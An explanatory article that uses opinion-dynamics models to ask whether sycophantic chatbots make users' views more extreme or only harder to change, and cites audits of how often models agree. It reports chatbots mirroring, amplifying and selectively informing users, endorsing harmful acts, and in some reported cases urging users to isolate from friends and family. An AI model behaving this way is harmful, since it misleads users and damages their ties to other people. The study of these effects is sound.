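# How beliefs drift when an agreeable AI chatbot replaces a person's social network

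## What would it mean for an agreeable chatbot to replace a person's social network?

An agreeable chatbot is a conversational AI program that fits its replies to the view its user has already stated. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It can affect what people believe, because people work out what they think partly by talking, and they now have some of the conversations with chatbots that they once had with friends, relatives and colleagues. Researchers can study this change using opinion dynamics, a field that describes mathematically how people's views shift as they hear the views of others. The field dates from the 1950s, but its work on chatbots is very new. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, observe that earlier models of chatbot-fed delusion included only a user and a chatbot. Their own model, which they believe is the first of its kind,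 also gives every user human neighbours.

Suppose Nadia lives in a town that is debating whether to close its centre to cars. She used to discuss questions like this with five friends, but two moved away and the other three had children. Now she discusses the closure mostly with a chatbot.

Nadia's opinion on this one question, x, is a number from -1 (fully against) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (fully in favour). Suppose her opinion is 0.4, mildly in favour. Her friends' opinions are 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, -0.1 and -0.5, so their average, f, is 0.1. An opinion's extremity is its distance from neutral, so the friend at -0.5 is a little more extreme than Nadia, though on the other side.

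Certainty is separate from how extreme an opinion is. Nadia could be quite sure of a moderate opinion, such as that the centre should close at weekends only. Stability is how little her opinion moves when other people's views change, and whether it returns to where it was once some influence on her stops. A person can become more certain, or harder to budge, without becoming more extreme, and much of the confusion about chatbots and belief comes from treating certainty, stability and extremity as the same thing.

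Nadia also cycles to work and has twice had a near miss with a van. Her anchor, s, is what she would think about the question if she had no one else to talk to. Her anchor weight, λ, is how much weight she keeps giving that view, however much she hears from others. The last quantity, the AI share, w, is the fraction of the conversational influence on her that comes from the chatbot. This can differ from the chatbot's share of her time, because she might type to it every evening and disregard most of what it produces, but remember one remark from an old friend for a month.

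### Averaging, one round at a time

A model of opinion dynamics has few parts. As Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, set it out, there are people joined in a network, a number for each person's opinion, and a rule for how each number changes in response to the others. The simplest rule for opinions on a sliding scale is repeated averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 and which John French had anticipated in the 1950s. Everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, usually counting their own:

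xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and pᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Nadia gives half the weight to her own current opinion and a tenth to each friend. (These numbers, like all the numbers about Nadia, are illustrations and come from no study.) After one round of conversation she stands at

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 - 0.1 - 0.5) = 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25

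If her friends all know one another and weigh opinions in the same way, their opinions move too. The sceptic moves from -0.5 to -0.11 and the enthusiast from 0.6 to 0.33. Nadia moves to 0.19 in the next round and to about 0.17 in the one after, and all six gradually approach 0.15, the mean of their starting opinions. Modellers call this end state consensus.

An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so nobody in a DeGroot group can become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. Under the same averaging rule, someone who hears only their own opinion never changes it.

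These results follow mathematically from the averaging rule, but algebra can't establish whether Nadia follows that rule. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a long review from the physics side of the field, describes a rival rule called directional updating, in which any message in favour pushes a person further in favour and any message against pushes them the other way, wherever they stood before. Suppose Nadia, at 0.4, hears from the friend at -0.5. Both rules move her down, so an observer who saw only that conversation could not tell which one she was using. If she instead hears her own 0.4 repeated back, averaging leaves her where she is, but Starnini and colleagues point out that under directional updating her own opinion can push her further in the direction she already leans.

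The chatbot question is therefore hard to settle by modelling alone, because an agreeable chatbot puts people in the situation where the rules give different predictions. A model can show which assumption a conclusion depends on, and so what an experiment would have to measure.

DeGroot's rule also leaves out the anchor that the Friedkin-Johnsen model adds. It assumes Nadia listens to everyone in her circle, however far their opinions are from hers, while bounded-confidence models set a limit on that distance. It represents people's positions but not their reasons for them, which Bayesian models include. It doesn't represent certainty either, so if Nadia became twice as sure of her 0.4, her x would still be 0.4.

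### Missing voices and distrusted ones

People who worry about Nadia's situation tend to call it an echo chamber, meaning a social setting in which a person hears mostly their own side and either distrusts the other side or never meets it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) that distrusting the other side and never meeting it are separate conditions with different causes and cures.

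In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other voices. A bubble can form without anyone planning it, because people choose friends they like and then rely on them for news. In an echo chamber, as Nguyen uses the term, members may hear other voices but have learned to distrust them. He defines an echo chamber as a community that trusts insiders much more than outsiders and requires members to share certain core beliefs, including the beliefs that sustain this distrust.

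Bubbles and echo chambers respond differently to dissent. Someone in a bubble has no particular reason to dismiss a fact or an argument they had missed, so hearing it can be enough to burst the bubble. In an echo chamber, hearing dissent may make things worse. Nguyen's toy example is a cult leader who teaches that outsiders are controlled by alien ghosts and will deny that the ghosts exist. Each time an outsider denies it, as the leader predicted, the followers have a little more reason to trust the leader.

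In Nadia's case, the chatbot seems to have created a bubble. Her friends are no longer part of the conversation, but her opinion of them hasn't changed, and if she has dinner with the sceptic next week, she will presumably listen.

Another of Nguyen's points about bubbles fits Nadia even better. Someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses advisers for sharing that belief should give their agreement very little weight, because the way they were chosen guaranteed it. A chatbot that repeats whatever opinion a user gives it is the extreme case. Its agreement is about as informative to Nadia as a second copy of the same newspaper. If she still treats it as a second opinion, she will become more certain without any new evidence, even if her position stays the same.

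In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose that chatbots differ from a social media feed because the user shapes the chatbot's outputs turn by turn, and those outputs in turn shape what the user believes. So a user who starts to suspect the people around them can soon be reading replies that agree.

Something like this appears in the worst cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. One behaviour they looked for was the chatbot explaining away evidence against the user's belief, as a discrediting story does in Nguyen's echo chambers. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a man who came to believe he was living in a simulation and followed a chatbot's instructions to have "minimal interactions" with friends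 and family. A lawsuit reported by Landymore, in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family*, makes a similar allegation about a 23-year-old who later killed himself. Advice to stay away from people removes their voices but may not teach distrust of them, so these last two cases fall somewhere between bubble and echo chamber. All of these cases came to light because something had gone badly wrong, so while they show that a chatbot can play this part, they can't be used to estimate how often one does.

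Distrust of friends could also grow without any prompting from the chatbot. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which participants saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. If people judge their friends the same way, a friend who argues will start to seem more biased than a chatbot that never argues. The experiments covered only chatbots, so extending the finding to friends is a guess for now.

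An echo chamber in Nguyen's sense is a community, so one user and one program don't strictly qualify. But the harm comes from the gap in trust he describes, which can also open between a single person and everyone they know. In the averaging model, a bubble means that Nadia hears from her friends less often, while an echo chamber means that she gives their views less weight when she does hear from them. Having dinner with them more often would fix the bubble, but it would do little if she had stopped giving their views any weight.

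### Three ways to agree

So far "agreeable" has covered several behaviours, and the models' results differ for each. Suppose Nadia types that closing the centre is, on balance, probably a good idea.

The chatbot might reply, "Yes, on balance it probably is." This is mirroring, where the reply expresses exactly the user's current opinion, so an opinion of 0.4 gets a reply of 0.4. Mirroring can develop gradually. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that the accumulated context of long conversations can lead a model to start mirroring the user's viewpoints.

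Or it might reply, "It's much more than a good idea, and the town should have done it years ago." This is amplifying, or returning a stronger version of what the user said. A simple model can either multiply the opinion by a gain, g, greater than 1, or move it further from neutral by a fixed overshoot, δ. With g = 1.5 or δ = 0.2, Nadia's 0.4 comes back as 0.6. But a nearly neutral opinion of 0.1 comes back as 0.15 with the gain and 0.3 with the overshoot.

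Or it might reply, "Towns that have done this often report cleaner air, and many shopkeepers who opposed it have changed their minds." This is selective informing, which means offering reasons or facts mainly because they support the user's view. Every word may be true, but the reply leaves out the trouble with deliveries and the residents who cannot walk far. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes this behaviour precisely. A sycophantic chatbot draws the examples that would turn up if the user's hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw its examples from the world as it is.

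Researchers have tended to call all of this sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and separated open agreement from subtler forms such as framing, selective evidence and omission. On matters of opinion, 30 of the papers dealt with the open kind and 16 with the subtle kind. Yet the 106 experts they surveyed considered both kinds about equally sycophantic. On a scale from -3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic), they gave open ways of siding with a user's position an average of 1.13 and subtle ways 1.20. The effects on users may differ more. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

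### More extreme than what?

Suppose Nadia still gives half the weight to her own opinion, but the AI share of the other half is now 0.8. The chatbot then gets a weight of 0.4, and her five friends share the remaining 0.1. The table shows her opinion after one round of averaging, again only as an illustration.

| Whom Nadia talks to | Her opinion after one round | Compared with where she began (0.4) | Compared with where friends alone would have left her (0.25) |
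|---|---|---|---|
| Friends only | 0.25 | less extreme | the same |
| Mostly a mirroring chatbot | 0.37 | slightly less extreme | more extreme |
| Mostly an amplifying chatbot (g = 1.5) | 0.45 | more extreme | more extreme |

The table has no row for selective informing because averaging combines positions and can't represent how much a one-sided list of facts influences its reader.

People misunderstand each other about the middle row because they compare Nadia's opinion with different baselines. After talking to the mirroring chatbot, she is slightly closer to neutral than when she started, but more extreme than she would have been after an evening with her friends. A headline that says chatbots "make people more extreme" could refer to either comparison.

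The answers can also be reversed. If Nadia's friends were instead keen campaigners who average 0.8, an evening with them alone would take her from 0.4 to 0.6. With the mirroring chatbot at the same AI share, she would reach only 0.44, which is more extreme than where she began but much less extreme than where her friends would have left her. This case is plausible. Psychologists have long studied group polarization, in which members of a group that already leans one way lean further after talking together.

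To learn whether people's opinions become more extreme, a researcher can ask for them before and after people use a chatbot. To learn whether those opinions end up more extreme than if people had talked to their friends instead, the researcher also needs a similar group who spent the same amount of time talking to their friends.

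## How much conversation do chatbots take over, and how agreeable are they?

The last example gave Nadia an AI share of 0.8, so the chatbot had four times the influence of all her friends combined. Very few people can be near that figure across everything they talk about, but it is much easier to reach on a single question.

By mid-2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users and received about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is roughly 3.6 messages per user per day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

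Most of these messages have little to do with anyone's opinions. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes an OpenAI study of 1.58 million messages. Guidance made up 28.3% of conversations, writing 28.1% and looking for information 21.3%. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that only 1.9% concerned relationships, feelings and personal reflection. If the same percentage holds for messages, the average user sends one about these topics roughly every two weeks. The study had no separate category for politics, so a question about closing a town centre to cars would probably count as guidance or information.

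*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". This is compatible with the OpenAI study's finding, because the survey counts people and the study counts messages. Many people may have had such a conversation while few have them often. But the trend is towards personal use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady fall in work-related messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025.

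### Words from people and words from a chatbot

Estimating what share of conversation chatbot messages make up requires knowing how much people talk to each other. Pfeifer and Mehl (2026), in *Sliding Into Silence?*, pooled 22 studies from 2005 to 2019 in which about 2,200 people wore recorders that sampled their daily lives. On average, they spoke about 12,700 words a day. That average fell by 338 words a year, and by 452 among people under 25. In *Are we talking less?*, an interview with Rajalakshmi (2026), Mehl says much of the loss may be small exchanges with cashiers, neighbours and strangers. Chatbots can't have caused this decline, since the recordings stop three years before ChatGPT appeared.

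In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the average chat lasted three minutes. The chatbot produced about 160 words to the participant's 80, and each of its replies was about 36 words long. Everyday replies are often longer, so the table below also includes a reply length of 200 words, which is a guess. The "heavy user" chats for an hour a day at the experiment's pace. All the rows are illustrations and assume that people hear about as many words as they speak.

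| User | Words a day from the chatbot | Words a day from people | Chatbot's share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, short replies | 130 | 12,700 | 1% |
| Typical, 200-word replies | 720 | 12,700 | 5% |
| Heavy, one hour a day | 3,200 | 12,700 | 20% |
| Heavy, and hears half as much from people | 3,200 | 6,350 | 34% |

These shares are probably a little high, because the human column leaves out texts and emails. Even so, they are far below 0.8, both for the typical user and for someone who spends an hour a day with a chatbot and has lost half their human conversation.

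### From words to influence

The AI share, w, is a share of influence, and there are several reasons why it could be far from the share of words. One is trust. Let n_c be the words a person gets from the chatbot, n_f the words they get from people, and r the weight they give a chatbot's word compared with a person's. Then

w = r × n_c / (r × n_c + n_f)

For the heavy user with 12,700 words from people, w is 0.20 if a chatbot's word counts as much as a person's. It drops to 0.06 if a chatbot's word counts for a quarter as much, and rises to 0.43 if it counts for three times as much. The range is wide because no one has directly measured r, the weight of a chatbot's word relative to a person's.

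The chatbot's share of influence also depends on which people influence the user. Most human talk is not about matters of opinion, and most of it may not be with friends. In *Real-Life Language Use Across Different Interlocutors*, which also used recordings of daily life, 57% of participants' recorded conversations were with a spouse and only 11% with friends alone. (The split would differ for someone without a spouse.) Eleven per cent of 12,700 words is about 1,400, less than half of what the heavy user reads from the chatbot. If only friends influenced that user, w would be about 0.7 even if the user trusted them and the chatbot equally.

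But the models follow one opinion at a time, and this makes the biggest difference to the AI share. Suppose Nadia reads 2,000 words from the chatbot about the town centre over a month and hears 500 from her friends. Her AI share on the closure is 0.8, although the chatbot supplies well under 1% of the words in her month. A person can have a tiny AI share overall and a very large one on topics they don't discuss with anyone else. Reasonable values are therefore 0.05 for a typical user's conversation as a whole, 0.2 for a heavy user's, and 0.8 for a question someone takes mainly to a chatbot.

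### Does the chatbot replace friends or join them?

The chatbot's share of words is 20% if the heavy user's 3,200 words are added to ordinary conversation, and 25% if they replace words exchanged with people one for one. The difference is small when measured by volume alone. It would be larger if talking to a chatbot changed what people discuss with their friends or how they feel about those conversations.

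In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. They built three versions of the same chatbot. The agreeable one supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning.

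In the first two studies, people who were asked about a personal problem wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But after an actual conversation, those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated it well above the neutral one on both kinds of support, though they found it no more informative.

In the third study, 592 people described a personal situation, discussed it with the agreeable or the neutral chatbot, and then imagined discussing it with a particular friend, partner or relative. Compared with the neutral chatbot's users, the agreeable chatbot's users expected to need more effort to be understood by that person (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). The statistic d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small.

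The feeling of having talked enough may matter more for beliefs than the expected effort does. If Nadia has already discussed the closure with her chatbot, she might have dinner with her friends and not bring it up. Her AI share on that question would rise even though she spent just as much time with friends. However, the study measured only the feeling, not whether people later had the conversation.

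The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, while a fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the agreeable chatbot's users ended up:

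- closer to treating the AI and their friends and family as equal sources of personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19);
- less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of seven (d = 0.20);
- no different in how much time they spent with other people (d = -0.03).

The paper's title combines two findings, but only the drop in satisfaction comes from weeks of use. The expectation of effort comes from a single conversation. The drop in satisfaction was also an exploratory result. Of the study's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice clearly changed, while feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and people's flattering views of themselves did not. The researchers tracked satisfaction weekly, but the group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so the satisfaction result compares an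 agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. It can't establish that people were less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

The drop in satisfaction most likely comes from people comparing other humans with the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. In an extra study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the chatbot instead turned people against those they were in conflict with, and found no increase in blame after one conversation. That is mildly reassuring about the kind of distrust that creates an echo chamber, though one conversation is a short test.

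In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice than to say so of the other chatbots.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by OpenAI and MIT that measured loneliness directly. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use reduced their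 contact with other people or whether people with little contact used the chatbot more. The trial also didn't vary how agreeable the chatbot was.

There is some evidence that an agreeable chatbot changes how people feel about human conversation, but no good evidence yet that it reduces how much they have. The studies lasted three or four weeks, which is not long for a friendship to fade. In the models, then, a rising AI share is at least as likely to come from changes in trust and topic as from fewer hours spent talking with people.

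### How often do chatbots agree?

The best-known measurement is the audit by Cheng and colleagues, who compared 11 AI models with human advisers. Their main set was 3,027 open-ended requests for advice that already had a human answer, from either a professional columnist or a popular reply on the discussion site Reddit. An AI judge sorted each reply by whether it openly endorsed what the person had done or planned, openly declined to, or did neither. The endorsement rate leaves out the replies that did neither:

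endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies)

AI models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists rates for 11 models, from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek. The average is 87%, compared with 39% for humans, a gap of 48 percentage points. A later version of the paper is the source of the widely repeated result that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". That figure should be read as percentage points, which is also how The Decoder reads the gaps. Read literally, it would put the models at only about 58% (39 × 1.49).

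The 49 per cent figure seems to be an average over two sets of questions, based on Stanford University's (2026) description. The second set was 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51 per cent of them. The human rate was zero because the researchers had selected the posts for that verdict, so the models' rate for this set can't be expressed as a percentage increase over the human one.

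A third set contained more than 6,000 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of them on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. How agreeable a model is when giving ordinary advice doesn't seem to determine how it responds to bad behaviour.

The audit's headline number is a poor direct input for a model of Nadia, partly because most replies took no open position. The number excludes between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice questions, and 68% of the human answers. Counting all the replies in the 2025 version, the models openly endorsed the user in about 25% of cases and people did so in about 12%. The ratio is still about two to one, but the gap shrinks to 13 points, and two of the smaller models endorsed the user no more often than people did. Cheng and colleagues note that a reply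 can also endorse a plan implicitly, by helping with it without comment. When they included such replies, the models were again more agreeable than people.

Second, the human advisers were strangers. A columnist or an anonymous commenter has no friendship to protect, so Nadia's friends may well be gentler with her. The audit shows that chatbots agree more than strangers on the internet do, but the gap between a chatbot and a friend could be much smaller.

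The models in the audit were also old for this field, as the team tested them between March and August 2025. For a newer comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote 60 opening messages about 30 decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest savings. Each decision appeared twice, with the user leaning one way and then the other. They sent the messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini from 2026, and counted the considerations in each first reply for and against the user's leaning. A chatbot that ignored the leaning would average 50% in favour.

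All 102 models favoured the user's side. About three-quarters did so less than the chatbot in the economists' own experiment, where 62% of the considerations it gave over a full conversation supported the user. None came close to being a pure supporter, and none was as one-sided as a version the economists had instructed to build up the user's confidence, which reached 77%. The first models were somewhat less agreeable than later ones, but since 2024 the supporting share has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change.

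This is good evidence against the idea that companies are steadily making chatbots more agreeable, at least in first replies about practical decisions, but weaker evidence about long personal conversations. MIT's work on personalisation, mentioned earlier, suggests that accumulated context can increase mirroring. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. The scoring method has a limitation too, because it gives 50% to any reply with no considerations either way. Over a quarter of the cases were like this, which pulls every model's score towards neutral.

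For selective informing, 62% supporting and 38% opposing is a reasonable starting value, with 77% supporting as a high one. The 87% endorsement rate instead measures how often a chatbot sides with the user when it takes a side. Neither audit measured how strong the agreement was compared with what the user had said. If Nadia is at 0.4, a reply at 0.4 (mirroring) and a reply at 0.9 (strong amplifying) both count as endorsement. The gain, g, and the overshoot, δ, still have no measured values.

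## Does constant agreement make a view more extreme, or only harder to change?

In the standard model of stubborn people, if the chatbot only repeats Nadia's opinion, her friends influence her much less, but she never becomes more extreme than she would have been with nobody to talk to. She can become much more extreme than that if the chatbot repeats her opinion in a stronger form and accounts for most of the influence on her.

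### Averaging with an anchor

The standard model here is the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It keeps DeGroot's repeated averaging but pulls each person back, in every round, towards a fixed opinion of their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢsᵢ + (1-λᵢ) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

A person follows DeGroot's rule if their anchor weight λ is 0 and ignores everyone else if it is 1. At values in between, people can disagree indefinitely because their anchors keep influencing their views.

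Modellers usually take the anchor, s, to be the opinion a person held when the discussion began. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) explains that everyone's final opinion is then a weighted average of the group's starting opinions, so nobody ends up outside their range. But Proskurnikov and Tempo's *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that the anchor can also come from elsewhere, such as the media. Nadia's anchor comes from cycling to work among vans, so she can start at 0.4 and have an anchor of 0.6.

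For one person with a chatbot and a fixed set of friends, the rule becomes

next x = λs + (1-λ)[w·m(x) + (1-w)f]

where m(x) is the opinion the chatbot expresses when the user's opinion is x. The friends' average, f, stays put, which means that Nadia's friends influence her but she doesn't influence them. The weights also stay the same however far apart she and her friends are, an assumption that bounded-confidence models drop.

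Suppose that λ is 0.2, s is 0.6, f is 0.1, and a mirroring chatbot has half the influence on her (w = 0.5). These numbers, and all the others about Nadia below, are illustrations. Starting from 0.4, her next opinion is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32

After another round she is at 0.29, then 0.28, and she settles at 0.27. This resting point doesn't depend on where she started.

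### How well does the rule fit people?

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has a better experimental record than its rivals. Researchers have never tested most models of opinion dynamics against real-world data, according to the conference abstract *Mass Validation of Opinion Dynamics Models*. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) repeats a claim by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is the only one backed by a sustained series of experiments on human subjects. The claim dates from 2017 and Friedkin co-invented the model, but the experiments are real and fairly demanding.

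*Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which groups of three or four students sat around a table and discussed how to allocate resources. One task was to choose the mix of carbohydrates, protein and fat for a sailing trip to Hawaii. Another was to divide new academic posts among three departments. Each student wrote down an answer in private, discussed the task with the group for up to half an hour, and then wrote down a final answer. They then divided 100 chips among the group members, including themselves, to show how much each person had influenced their final answer.

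All the weights, including the anchor weight, came from the chips, so the researchers had no numbers to adjust to improve the fit. Across four experiments, the correlation between predicted and actual changes of opinion was between 0.77 and 0.85. The rule therefore accounted for roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in how much people's opinions changed, which is very good for a formula with no fitted values.

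The result is probably a little overstated, though. The students handed out their chips after the discussion, when they already knew whose answer they had moved towards, so the weights did not predict those moves in advance. The students also knew that the aim was to agree.

Between 85% and 92.5% of the final answers lay inside the range of the group's starting answers, as averaging requires. Averaging can't produce the rest, and Friedkin and colleagues say it is an open question whether any model can predict them. Those are the answers of interest for the chatbot question, because people worry that a person will drift beyond everyone they listen to.

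In a fifth experiment the task had a correct answer, and about a third of the students initially got it wrong. Of the 30 groups, 27 reached agreement, all on the correct answer. Averaging can describe this only if the students who were wrong gave all their weight to someone who was right. People don't simply average their answers when one of them can show that an answer is correct.

Averaging does less well in a newer test. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, reanalysed experiments in which about 1,400 people estimated the correlation in a scatter plot. Most of them could then see up to three other people's estimates before revising their own. One player guessed 0.63, saw 0.14, 0.30 and 0.58, and moved to 0.45. Averaging predicts 0.46 if that player gave their own guess twice the weight of anyone else's. But another player guessed 0.14,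 saw 0.05, 0.35 and 0.75, and moved down to 0.10, whereas averaging with the same weights predicts a rise to 0.29.

Denton and colleagues compared averaging with a rule under which people tend to copy whichever opinion has others close to it. On nearly 10,000 rounds not used for fitting, the copying rule did better by their main measure in all five versions of the experiment, though the result was less clear by another measure. The averaging rule they tested was DeGroot's, but the Friedkin-Johnsen rule has the same form for a single revision, so the result counts against both.

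A mirroring chatbot would be more effective at keeping people's views from changing if people tend to copy the popular view. If Nadia counts the chatbot as one more voice, its opinion is identical to hers, and the two form a small cluster, which the copying rule treats as popular. She would then be less likely to adopt a friend's view, but she would have no reason to become more extreme.

We can also estimate how stubborn people are from the same data. In the averaging models that fitted best, people gave their own estimate between about 3 and 15 times the weight of another person's. With three other people's estimates in view, their own made up between 48% and 83% of the total weight. Nadia's anchor weight of 0.2 is much lower. A low value seems reasonable for friends who talk for months, as opposed to strangers who show each other one number. But it also makes her unusually easy to influence,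 and some of the more dramatic results below disappear if she is more stubborn.

None of these experiments used a chatbot or had people hear their own opinion repeated, which is the case where averaging and directional updating lead to different predictions. The following results are therefore best read as what would happen if people still averaged in that case.

### When the chatbot only repeats

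With a mirroring chatbot, m(x) = x. At the resting point the next opinion equals the current one, so

x = λs + (1-λ)[w·x + (1-w)f]

Collecting the terms in x gives

x = [λs + (1-λ)(1-w)f] / [1 - (1-λ)w]

This is a weighted average of two things, Nadia's anchor and her friends' average. The chatbot has no opinion of its own to add, so all it can do is change how much each of them counts. The friends' weight in this average, or their pull, is

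(1-λ)(1-w) / [1 - (1-λ)w]

and the anchor has the rest.

| AI share (w) | Pull of friends | Pull of anchor | Where Nadia settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Nadia ends up more extreme than her friends alone would have left her (0.20) at every AI share above zero. She ends up less extreme than she began (0.4) at a share of 0.8, and slightly more extreme at 0.9. She never passes her anchor of 0.6, even if she hears only the chatbot, because an average of 0.6 and 0.1 can't be more than 0.6.

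The larger effect is on how easily her friends can change her view. Suppose all five of them read a report on failing shops and their average falls from 0.1 to -0.5. Without the chatbot, Nadia moves from 0.20 to -0.28 and changes sides. At an AI share of 0.9, the same shift among her friends moves her only about a third as far, from 0.46 to 0.29, and she is still in favour.

The formula for where Nadia's opinion settles is the same whether she has a mirroring chatbot or is more stubborn and has none. With an AI share of 0.9, her opinion settles where it would without a chatbot if her anchor weight were 0.71 instead of 0.2. Someone who knew only where her opinion settled could not tell whether she had become more stubborn or had started using a chatbot.

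If Nadia deleted the app, this model predicts that she would return to 0.20 after a single round with her friends, whereas a stubborn person would stay stubborn. Her quick return depends on her friends still being there and on her giving their views the same weight as before. If some have drifted away, or if she has come to find them tiresome, they would influence her less.

The chatbot also slows Nadia down. In each round, her distance from her resting point shrinks to (1-λ)w times its previous value. With no chatbot she gets there at once, but at an AI share of 0.9 she needs about seven rounds to cover 90% of the distance. The model doesn't specify whether a round is a message, an evening or a month, so it can't be used to predict how long this takes.

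Mirroring can also make people more moderate. Suppose Nadia's anchor is only 0.2, but her friends are the keen campaigners who average 0.8. With friends alone, she settles at 0.68. She settles at 0.60 when the AI share is 0.5, and at 0.37 when it is 0.9. The chatbot weakens her friends' influence as before, but in this case that influence was making her more extreme.

A chatbot that mirrors people's views moves them towards what they would think on their own. That could be more or less extreme than what they think now, depending on the views of the people they used to talk to. If a member of a radical group has private doubts, a chatbot that repeats those doubts back might do some good, as long as the doubts are real and years in the group have not also changed what the person would think alone.

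### When the reply is stronger than the opinion

Now suppose the chatbot amplifies, with a gain of 1.5, so that m(x) = 1.5x. Opinions can't go beyond 1 or -1, so the reply can't either. As long as the reply stays within these limits, the resting point is

x = [λs + (1-λ)(1-w)f] / [1 - (1-λ)wg]

Mirroring changes only the denominator, which the gain, g, makes smaller, so the resting point becomes more extreme. With her original anchor of 0.6 and friends at 0.1, Nadia now settles at her anchor when the AI share is 0.625 and beyond it at any higher share. At a share of 0.9 she settles at 0.85, which is further in favour than her anchor, her starting point or any of her friends.

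Her stubbornness has no effect on where the crossing happens. When she is exactly at her anchor it pulls her neither way, so the crossing depends only on whether the chatbot pushes her up harder than her friends pull her down. The two are equal when

w = (s - f) / (gs - f)

which is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for Nadia. A higher anchor weight would keep her closer to 0.6 on either side of the crossing but wouldn't prevent it.

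The next table shows how much the result depends on the gain. In the last column, the chatbot argues for full closure (a reply of 1) whatever Nadia types, which is the strongest possible push in favour.

| AI share (w) | Mirroring (g = 1) | g = 1.1 | g = 1.5 | Reply always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
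| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

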